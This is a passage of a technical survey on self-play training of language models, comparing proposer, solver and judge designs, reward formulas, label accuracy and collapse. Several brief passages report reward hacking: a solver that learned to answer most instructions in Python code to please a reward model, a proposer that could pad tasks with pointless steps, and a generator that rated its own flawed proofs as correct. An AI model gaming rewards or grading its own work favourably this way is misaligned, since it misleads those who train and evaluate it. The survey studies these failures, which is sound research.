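| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
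| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training on deduction alone kept half of the 7.0-point overall gain. Training only the solver, with the same model still writing the problems, kept 5.6 points, which means that training the proposer to write better problems added 1.4. Showing the proposer past examples added 3.0, so the variety of problems mattered more than the difficulty reward.

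Attempts to make the problems harder or more varied mostly failed. One version prompted the model to build new programs from old ones, but the new program often just returned the old one's result unchanged. Extra rewards for complex or unusual code made no clear difference.

The researchers also tried stripping comments from the programs, since these sometimes explained what the code did, but performance fell significantly. They suggest that comments work as hints from the proposer to the solver and make some otherwise impossible problems solvable. Some programs even contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing those variables also hurt performance, so the final method leaves them in. The Python check compares only values, so it can't distinguish an answer the solver reasoned out from one it copied from the code. The difficulty reward limits such leaks, because the proposer gets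 no reward for a problem whose answer is obvious every time.

### What "zero data" leaves in place

The "zero" in the name refers only to the problems and answers used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, including programs of the kind it now had to write. This starting knowledge affected the results. The 7B coder model began with a lower mathematics average than the general-purpose model but finished slightly higher. Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at both mathematics and coding, gained the least.

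People also chose Python and the three types of task, and wrote the filters and reward formulas. In the proposer's prompt, they asked for programs that need long, multi-step reasoning, suggested techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming, and described the result as an IQ test. AZR therefore started with human guidance about what makes a problem useful.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner did not need a collection of human programs. When the researchers filled the starting buffers with programs from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, scores on programming benchmarks rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point as with self-written programs, and mathematics scores ended up lower. The researchers say the method still needs human oversight, partly because of an "uh-oh moment" in the Llama model's reasoning.

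### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher score on single attempts can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it solves familiar ones more often. Pass@k helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 96% of such problems at least once, and the trained model only half.

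Chae and colleagues tested the 3B and 7B coder models on two programming benchmarks and AIME, before and after AZR training. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem and the base models did better with many, which suggests sharpening. However, the base models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, and they conclude that self-play preserves the base model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They suspect that the changing supply of problems helps.

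They also argue that, in principle, AZR cannot go beyond the base model. In their idealised account, each update multiplies a solution's probability by a weight and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, as in the selection rule. A solution that has zero probability under the base model therefore stays at zero.

The argument is sound but has little bearing on real models, which give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. For this case, Chae and colleagues use a weaker bound, in which the total probability of very unlikely solutions can grow by at most a constant factor at each step. They conclude that this probability stays negligible, but the growth can compound. At 5% per step, the bound would allow growth by a factor of about 40 billion over 500 steps. Their analysis also treats each problem separately, but training a real model on one problem changes its answers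 to others.

Evidence from larger models suggests that both effects occur, at different times. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled ordinary reinforcement learning to a trillion parameters, tracked the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The paper interprets the early rise as the discovery of dormant reasoning patterns in the base model. The study did not use self-play, so it is unclear whether AZR would follow the same course at that scale.

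Chae and colleagues found that the model's outputs became less varied during AZR training, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a possible obstacle because it leaves fewer unusual solutions to reinforce. Variety declined more slowly when the researchers froze the proposer, and the proposer's outputs were more varied than the solver's throughout.

### Explorer-Zero: tasks in a changing environment

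AZR's programs start afresh on every run, but in many practical tasks each action changes what is possible next. A model cannot put a plate in a cupboard until it has found the plate, and its first view of the kitchen may not show whether there is one. A proposer that writes tasks without first exploring the environment will produce many that are impossible.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solved this by having the proposer carry out its own task. The proposer first explores the environment, then states what it intends to do and does it, optionally marking intermediate steps as subtasks. The program saves the state of the environment at each subtask and at the end. Finally, the proposer writes a description of the task. This restores the guarantee that Alice provided in asymmetric self-play, because the proposer has just completed every task it sets.

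The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description. If its final state matches the saved one, it earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached at some point. The comparison covers only what has changed since the start and treats interchangeable objects, such as two apples, as equal. A fair solution to a vague description could still fail, because the check compares states and doesn't consider what the description means.

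Partial credit matters because a solver often fails every attempt at a long task. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains no success about 85% of the time. With a right-or-wrong reward, all 16 then earn 0 and provide no training signal for GRPO. Reducing the chance of a group with no success to below 5% would take at least 299 rollouts per task. With credit for subtasks, a rollout that completed two still scores higher than one that completed none.

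The proposer's reward combines a difficulty reward, which peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, with bonuses of 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each type of action used. These bonuses can outweigh the difficulty reward, and a valid task earns them even if the solver never completes it. The proposer could therefore have padded its tasks with pointless steps, but Liu and colleagues traced which actions contributed to the final result and found that a larger share did when subtasks earned a reward. In one published example, however, the filter missed a task in which the proposer counted logging in to an app as a subtask, against its instructions.

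The tasks became more complex during training. An early task in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, was to add a reminder to a to-do list, and a later one was to create a playlist with a given title and add four named songs. The researchers also tested the method in ALFWorld, a household described in text, and in ScienceWorld, a similar setting for science experiments. They compared it with two other self-play methods, R-Zero and Self-Challenging. Their adaptation of R-Zero treats the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. In Self-Challenging, a proposer that receives no training writes the tasks and the programs that check them.

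| Training | ALFWorld (4B model) | ScienceWorld (4B) | AppWorld (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks. People had spent five months creating that benchmark's data. Self-play followed by training on human tasks gave the best results everywhere, but it also used more training steps than training on human tasks alone.

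In separate tests, the 4B model scored 4.8% on ScienceWorld, below its untrained score, when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring and a majority vote decided which final state was correct. Adding exploration and saved final states raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. The last step changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped more.

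People still had to build the environments, and a program must be able to save and reset their state. Checking the saved states also shows only whether a task is complete, not whether completing it is safe or appropriate. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends execution checks to questions about video, which has no such state to reset. It uses an execution trace, rather than a vote or a judge model, to determine whether a question is valid and whether an answer is right.

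### LURE: choosing only the difficulty

AZR's proposer writes the whole program, and Explorer-Zero's can set any task it manages to do itself. The proposer has much less freedom in LURE, the method Yu, Chen and Tan (2026) present in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*. It chooses only a difficulty setting, then one human-written program generates the problem and another checks the solution.

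Yu and colleagues describe this as a chase in which the proposer, or evader, tries to stay just ahead of the solver, or pursuer. The pursuer consists of one model that plans and another that carries out the plan. If the pursuer succeeds in a share p of its eight rollouts, the evader earns the smaller of p and 1 − p, so its reward is highest when the pursuer succeeds half the time. A penalty for repeating the same kind of problem keeps the evader from settling on a single setting.

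The solver earns 1 for completing a problem and up to 0.25 for partial progress, which the checking program measures after each step. A step without progress costs 0.0125. With these amounts, a complete solution earns more than an incomplete one in any episode of up to 80 steps. A KL penalty keeps each model close to its version at the start of the current round. This reference version changes every round, so the penalty slows training without tying it permanently to the original model.

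The researchers used three kinds of problem: questions about family relationships (PhantomWiki), instructions with conditions that a program can check (IFEval), and logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic). They trained one set of models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all three.

| Training | PhantomWiki | IFEval | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 63.0% | 11.6% |
| GRPO on collected problems | 43.3% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
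| Self-generated problems, fixed after round one | 37.5% | 58.4% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero | 50.8% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| LURE | 65.8% | 61.2% | 16.9% |

LURE led the other trained models in every column, but on IFEval all the trained models did worse than the untrained one. LURE's lead was largest on PhantomWiki, which has only 120 test questions. On that benchmark, the evader's first problems were too hard, but it learned to choose easier ones, and the solver's success on the test questions rose from about 27% to 65.8%. Without a learned evader, LURE's mean over the three benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 37.4%, a larger drop than from removing any other single part. In AZR, training the proposer had added only 1.4 points.

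Choosing a setting also takes fewer rollouts than writing problems and discarding the unsuitable ones. For the same 144 candidate problems per round, R-Zero used 1,440 rollouts and kept 36 problems for training, while LURE used 1,152 and trained on all 144.

An evaluation error shows how easily a reliable checker can give a misleading score. An R-Zero model first scored 68.0% on 300 ZebraLogic puzzles, but Yu and colleagues then discovered that the prompt for one of the roles contained the solution. Without it, the same model scored 6.0%, although the checking program had worked correctly both times.

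The skills LURE strengthened hardly carried over to other tasks. On nine benchmarks outside its training, with a plain prompt and no separate planner, the model's average rose from 34.1% to 34.7%. AZR's gains on unfamiliar benchmarks were many times larger, but its Qwen models had not had the instruction training that LURE's starting model had received.

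## 2025 to 2026: splitting the model into proposer, solver and judge

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner and LURE, programs decide whether an answer is right, but most questions have no such program. Several teams have tried to fill this gap by giving copies of the model separate jobs. One copy writes questions, another answers them, and in some designs a third judges the answers.

### Two ancestors from 2024

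Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, in which a model plays against its own previous version. The old version writes a response y′ to each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset. The new version learns to tell y′ from the dataset's own response, y, by minimising

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ · [log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))].

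The loss falls when the new model makes y more probable, and y′ less probable, than the old model did. This is the DPO loss that V-STaR used for its verifier, except that the dataset's response is always the preferred one. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's, so that nothing distinguishes y from y′. SPIN can therefore match its reference text, but its training objective does not reward surpassing it. In their experiment, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought little or no gain. The paper describes the reference responses as human, but they come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues written by ChatGPT. In one example,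 the model at first invented exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute. After one round of training, it left the figures out, as the reference response did.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading a response out of five. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair for DPO.

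Two rounds of this training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following that GPT-4 grades. The model's own grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. The judge also depended on outside checks. The initial training included a grading example only if its scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had, and the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions and decide when to stop each round.

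### R-Zero, step by step

Both methods take their prompts from people or from a fixed model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with a base model and no questions at all. They make two copies, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the frozen solver attempts each one ten times. If a share p of the attempts gives the most common answer, the challenger earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition. It trains on these rewards for five steps.
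2. The challenger, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions. The solver attempts each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree with the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains on those questions for 15 steps with GRPO, with the pseudo-labels as the answer key.
5. The next round starts from the updated challenger and solver.

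The repetition penalty groups similarly worded questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a fifth of the batch consists of near-copies, each of them loses 0.2. Removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 49.1 to 45.8, and removing the filter instead lowered it to 47.4. The challenger is also prompted to answer each question, but the method uses only the solver's vote.

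The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra training on mathematical text. In the "untrained challenger" runs, only the solver learns.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
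| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero scored higher than the Absolute Zero Reasoner on all four models, although it has no interpreter to check its answers. Its questions are mathematics problems rather than programs, which makes them closer to the benchmarks. Training the challenger accounted for 4.9 of the 7.4 points gained by the 4B Qwen model but only 1.6 of the 5.1 points gained by the 8B model. In a separate comparison, the 4B model scored 49.0 after GRPO on labelled mathematics problems alone, about the same as after R-Zero alone, and 51.3 after R-Zero followed by the labelled problems. Neither these experiments nor the Absolute Zero ones included a control run with random rewards.

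### What the difficulty reward measures

R-Zero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner reward different questions. The table compares their reward functions with a common theoretical alternative, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward.

| Reward | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p (Absolute Zero) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 minus twice the distance from p to 1/2 (R-Zero) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
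| p(1 − p) (variance) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the shape of a reward matters more than its size. R-Zero's reward and the variance both peak at p = 1/2, unlike Absolute Zero's reward, but the variance falls more gently. At p = 1/8, the variance is 44% of its maximum, while R-Zero's reward is 25% of its maximum. LURE's reward, the smaller of p and 1 − p, is half of R-Zero's, so the two have the same shape.

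The case for a peak at one half comes from a bound on how much the solver still has to learn. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the KL divergence between the solver and an ideal solver is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solver's probability of earning the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This bound is largest at p = 1/2. The argument requires the reward to track the right answer.

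In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, p is a success rate, because Python supplies the correct answer. In R-Zero, p is only the share of attempts that agree with one another. Consider three questions, each with ten attempts:

- Five attempts give the correct answer, and the other five are scattered.
- Five attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one, and one gives something else.
- The question contradicts itself, and the attempts split evenly between two readings.

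All three have p = 1/2, so all three earn the challenger the full reward and pass the filter, but only the first gets a correct pseudo-label. If a question has only two plausible answers, agreement can't fall below one half, and the challenger earns most when the two are tied and the vote is a coin toss. When the solver's attempts nearly all agree, the vote is usually more reliable, but the challenger earns almost nothing and the filter discards the question. Shafayat and colleagues had delayed the collapse of majority-vote training by selecting questions with strong agreement, whereas R-Zero selects against such questions.

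### The decline of R-Zero's labels

Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by sampling 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and using GPT-4o's answers as the key. The pseudo-labels were right on 79% of the first set, 69% of the second and 63% of the third. The questions had become harder, since the first-round solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. The third-round solver did slightly better than the first-round solver on both sets, so the solver had not got worse.

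GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these percentages are estimates. When Google's Gemini supplied the answer key, label accuracy for the 4B model fell further, from 71% to 56%, 49% and then 42% over four rounds. Accuracy declined under both answer keys, though the levels differed. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, point to a similar fall in VisPlay, a self-play method for questions about images, from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

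The solver's benchmark scores eventually fell as well. The 4B model's average rose to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Wrong labels may contribute, but the researchers found no level of label accuracy at which decline set in. They report that a 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. The evidence from the smaller model is weak because its first drop was only 0.2 points. The researchers suspect that training only on self-written text also narrows the model's outputs and amplifies its biases.

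Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, added another model to the challenger's reward. Two copies of the Qwen solver, run at different temperatures, and a Llama model each answer every question. The challenger earns a bonus when the three solvers' most common answers differ. The bonus is 0.58 when two solvers agree and 1 when all three differ, and it counts at half weight.

Compared with R-Zero, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on competition mathematics and fell by 0.6 on GSM8K. The new method trained the R-Zero solver for another round, so the extra training may explain the gain. Selvendran and Zhang tested only one such round. The labels still came from a majority vote, so the Llama model influenced which questions the challenger wrote more than which answers the solver learned.

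### Paying the proposer for more than difficulty

Later designs reward the proposer for other properties of a question. Language Self-Play, which Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues at Meta introduced in September 2025, applies the proposer-solver game to open-ended instructions. One model plays both roles, and a fixed reward model scores the solver's responses. The proposer earns the negative of that score, so it can raise its reward by writing nonsense. To discourage this, the researchers had the starting model grade each exchange for quality and added the grade to both roles' rewards.

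A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did about as well on AlpacaEval as one trained on human-written instructions. The added grade discourages nonsense, but the same model writes the instructions and grades them. The solver could also still exploit the reward model. With a different reward model, it learned to answer most instructions in Python code, whether or not code was useful.

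*Agent0* gives the solver a Python interpreter. It keeps R-Zero's rewards for uncertainty and variety, and also rewards the proposer for questions that lead the solver to use the interpreter. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains that uncertainty alone is a poor guide here because it measures how confused the solver is, not whether a tool would help. Agent0 raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average scores by 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning, relative to the starting scores. The interpreter can correct a miscalculation within an attempt, but the label still comes from a majority vote. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Agent0 gives less weight to questions on which the vote is divided.

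Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without votes and judges. The proposer writes a question together with a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the program then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes when the solver can see the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token without hint) − log p(token with hint)].

If the hint cuts the probability of every token from 0.6 to 0.3, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. DPO then trains the solver to prefer its answer with the hint over its answer without it. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because very large shifts make DPO unstable.

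This procedure doesn't test whether the hint is true. A false hint that the solver believes also makes its original answer less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that the solver can come close to the best possible policy, but the remaining gap in their bound grows with the number of pairs in which the hinted answer is worse, so the guarantee depends on hints usually helping. The paper reports gains of up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 on AIME 2025. Another team reran the method on two Qwen models and got AIME gains of 0.8 and 1.9 points.

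### Judges that learn

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge limits self-play, because the solver stops learning once the judge can't detect the differences between its answers. Their method trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. The solver earns the judge's score for its answer, and the challenger earns more when those scores are low. A filter keeps the questions on which the scores vary most.

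Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so J-Zero uses pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same question, and the solver's answer is assumed to be better because only the solver has practised answering. The other kind pairs the solver's direct answer with a combined answer, which is assumed to be better. To produce the combined answer, the challenger breaks the question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger puts the results together.

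Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these assumptions. The solver's answer won 88% of its comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. The combined answer won 21% in the first round, did not pass 50% until the fourth, and later reached 70–80%. So for the first three rounds, most of the pairs that treated the combined answer as better trained the judge on the wrong preference.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first column averages mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following tests, and the second averages open-ended writing and chat tests.

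| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. Chu and colleagues call training the judge the key to this result, and the version with a frozen judge did level off after about three rounds. But the frozen judge alone accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, not a copy of the solver. Its developers had trained it on preference data curated by people and AI systems, which the "zero data" in J-Zero's full title does not count.

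DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, applies trained judges to mathematical proofs. Answer keys and votes are of little use for proofs, because two proofs of a theorem rarely match word for word and a flawed argument can still reach a correct conclusion. Experts graded model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to list a proof's errors and predict the expert's grade.

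The verifier could still predict a low grade correctly while citing errors that were not in the proof. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, again starting from expert judgements, to check whether the listed errors were real and justified the grade. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the rated quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing its accuracy at predicting grades.

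The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator, which also had to grade its own proofs accurately. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported errors. In the last two rounds, these automatic grades completely replaced the experts' grades. With a lot of computation at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

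When DeepSeek asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier had learned from experts' grades to recognize flawed proofs.

### When a second role adds information

A judge helps only if it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones passes 54 right and 8 wrong answers, so 87% of the training set is correct. A judge that shares the solver's misconceptions might accept 90% of both. It would then pass 54 right and 36 wrong answers, leaving the training set 60% correct, the same as with no judge. Yang and colleagues warn of this kind of correlated error. They also warn that solvers, proposers and judges can adapt to one another while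 performance on independent tests stalls or declines.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a model helps even when every role starts as the same model. R-Zero tested a version in which one set of weights both wrote and solved the questions. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and then fell, while the two-model version reached 49.1 in the third. Its labels were also worse from the start, at 63% correct against 71%. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Training for one role may also have interfered with the other. Separate weights slowed the decline in label accuracy but did not stop it.

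J-Zero's combined answers are stronger evidence. From the fourth round on, an outside judge preferred them to the direct answers, although the same solver produced both. The advantage comes from extra computation, which helps because several easy questions can be more manageable than one hard one. The self-checking in He and colleagues' Countdown experiment relied on a similar gap in difficulty. Neither technique can correct an error that the model makes consistently and would repeat in every part of the problem.

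A role can also have information that the others lack. DARC (Fan, Ye and Lin, January 2026) first trains the proposer to write questions from documents at a requested difficulty. It trains the solver only afterwards, so the proposer's target does not shift whenever the solver improves. A teacher copy of the model then answers each question with the document in view, and a vote among its answers supplies the label. The student copy has to reach that answer without the document. The two copies reason the same way, but the teacher can look up facts that the student has to recall or work out. DARC raised scores by an average of 10.9 points across three models and nine benchmarks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) instead connects the proposer and solver to a search engine.

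*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines outside checks with majority votes. A proposer describes a picture and writes an easy and a hard question about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. Running the program shows whether it produces an image. The easy question tests whether the image matches the description, because the proposer has stated the answer in advance. The solver trains on the hard question, and its label is again a majority vote. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 50.2 to 53.5 in the first round, and two more rounds brought no further gain.

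Heakl and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of label directly. They asked people to check 500 self-generated questions about images, and the raters found that 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of labels from a model judge were wrong. In the researchers' own method, VQS, a parser turns each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. Hand-written programs then generate a question from the record and compute its answer. A checker confirms each fact behind the answer separately against the image, for example that a mug is blue.

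The parser, checker and solver all start from the same model, yet the raters judged 94% of the resulting answers correct. VQS improved a 2-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.2 points over ten benchmarks, compared with 1.0 for the best rival method, and the gain grew to 3.8 after three rounds. The programs compute answers from the record without error, so the model has to judge only small visual claims. If the model mistakes a green mug for a blue one, the parser and the checker may both repeat the mistake, and a vote between them would not reveal it.

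A judge's uncertainty does not expose such mistakes either. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) selects questions on which a self-judge is unsure, using the score 4p(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability that an answer is good. It cautions that an unsure judge may still be right. Judges can also make mistakes when they are sure. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model separated right from wrong answers well on hard problems but rated them too generously, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The paper proposes recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.

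## 2026: experiments on filtering tasks versus scoring answers

Self-play methods differ in how they filter questions for training and how they score answers. R-Zero does both using agreement among the solver's attempts, while the Absolute Zero Reasoner does both using Python. When such a method improves or collapses, the result alone does not show whether the filter or the scoring was responsible. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately and concluded that stability depends more on the task filter than on the reward for answers.

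### The design

One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles under different prompts. As proposer, it writes a Python program with an input and states the output it expects. As solver, it predicts the outputs of programs from a stored pool. The researchers changed three settings:

- The solver's reward is either grounded or intrinsic. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 rollouts that give the same answer, so if 12 agree, each of them earns 0.75.
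- The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts. In the grounded version, success means matching Python's output. In the intrinsic version, it means matching the output that the proposer stated, which may be wrong.
- The gate is on or off. When it is on, Python runs each program twice and the program enters the pool only if both runs finish with the same output, much as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. When it is off, every response in the right format enters.

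With both rewards intrinsic and the gate on, Python can reject programs but has no say in which answers earn a reward.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language they designed, so it could not have been in the model's training data. It has 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is −5. The interpreter returns a single integer or rejects the expression. The gate for this language admits an expression only if it returns an integer for all 25 combinations of x and y between −2 and 2, so it excludes DIV(x, y), which fails when y is 0.

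The table shows accuracy on test problems of the same kind as the training tasks.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
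| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The researchers did not run the eighth combination, an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver with the gate on. On Python, the model learned in every run with the gate on and collapsed in every run with it off. The same split appeared on two other tests, one on finding a program's input and one on writing code.

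The results for the small language are more mixed. Without the gate, grounded solvers stayed near the starting accuracy and only intrinsic solvers fell well below it. Each score comes from 150 problems, so chance could move it by about 8 points either way. The falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be explained by chance, but chance might explain the improvements in the gated runs.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward's grounding fails. The table does not support the claim about grounding, since both gated runs with an intrinsic solver stayed stable.

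### Two routes to failure

Without the gate, solvers trained with an intrinsic reward came to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and the share of correct answers. In both ungated Python runs, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps. The rollouts then agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. Every advantage was zero, so the reward could no longer correct them.

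Under an agreement reward, once the solver had settled on a false consensus, ambiguous tasks earned more than clean ones because agreement was easiest to reach on them. The ambiguous tasks therefore had more influence on training.

Solvers with a grounded reward failed because the pool filled with programs that have no single output. For example, a program that returns the first word of an unordered set can return a different word on each run. The same answer can then be right on one run and wrong on the next, so the reward stops carrying useful information. Grounded solvers did not collapse in the small language, whose interpreter cannot produce such ambiguity, and this supports the explanation.

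An uninformative reward could explain why a solver would stop learning, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. The ungated pool could also contain programs that crash, which may have contributed to the drop.

The gate never checks the solver's answers, so it is also unclear why it protects a solver that learns from agreement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a possible reason, based on mathematics training that included the same base model. The paper compares the weight updates from majority votes with those from correct answers. Wrong votes on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while correct answers pushed them in a shared direction. In a test with a smaller model, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update intact, but reversing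 the same share according to response length destroyed it.

The solver may give the same stock answer to all broken and ambiguous programs, which would be an error of the shared, damaging kind. If so, the gate would leave mostly mistakes that cancel, because it removes those programs. Pu and colleagues did not test this, and they gave the solver only eight problems per update. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction begins to dominate at around 37 to 50 problems per update, so the mistakes would have had to cancel over several updates.

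### The grounded-proposer paradox

In the ungated Python runs with an intrinsic solver, collapse came sooner with a grounded proposer, which has access to real outputs, than with one that relies on its own. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and rollouts reach a consensus on clean programs more quickly. The agreement reward then strengthens that consensus whether or not it is right.

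The reward formula suggests another explanation. Suppose 80% of attempts at one program are right, while at another only 10% are right and 60% share the same mistake. The grounded proposer earns 0.2 for the first program and 0.9 for the second, even though an agreement reward would strengthen the wrong answer on the second. An intrinsic proposer that makes the same mistake in its stated output earns only 0.4 for the second program, so its training favours such programs less strongly.

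The evidence for the paradox is weak under either explanation. Both ungated Python runs ended near zero accuracy, so they differ only in how quickly they got there. In the small language, the ungated run with the grounded proposer ended at 38% accuracy, against 18% for the other ungated run. With the gate on, Python accuracy was 67% with either kind of proposer.

### Letting some bad programs through

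The researchers next made the gate leaky, so that programs that failed the check entered the pool with a fixed probability, the leak rate. Valid programs always entered. The researchers tested seven leak rates from 0 to 100%, with both rewards intrinsic.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on Python output prediction fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but 0.4% at 40%. The gap was therefore an early sign of the collapse, although measuring it requires the correct outputs.

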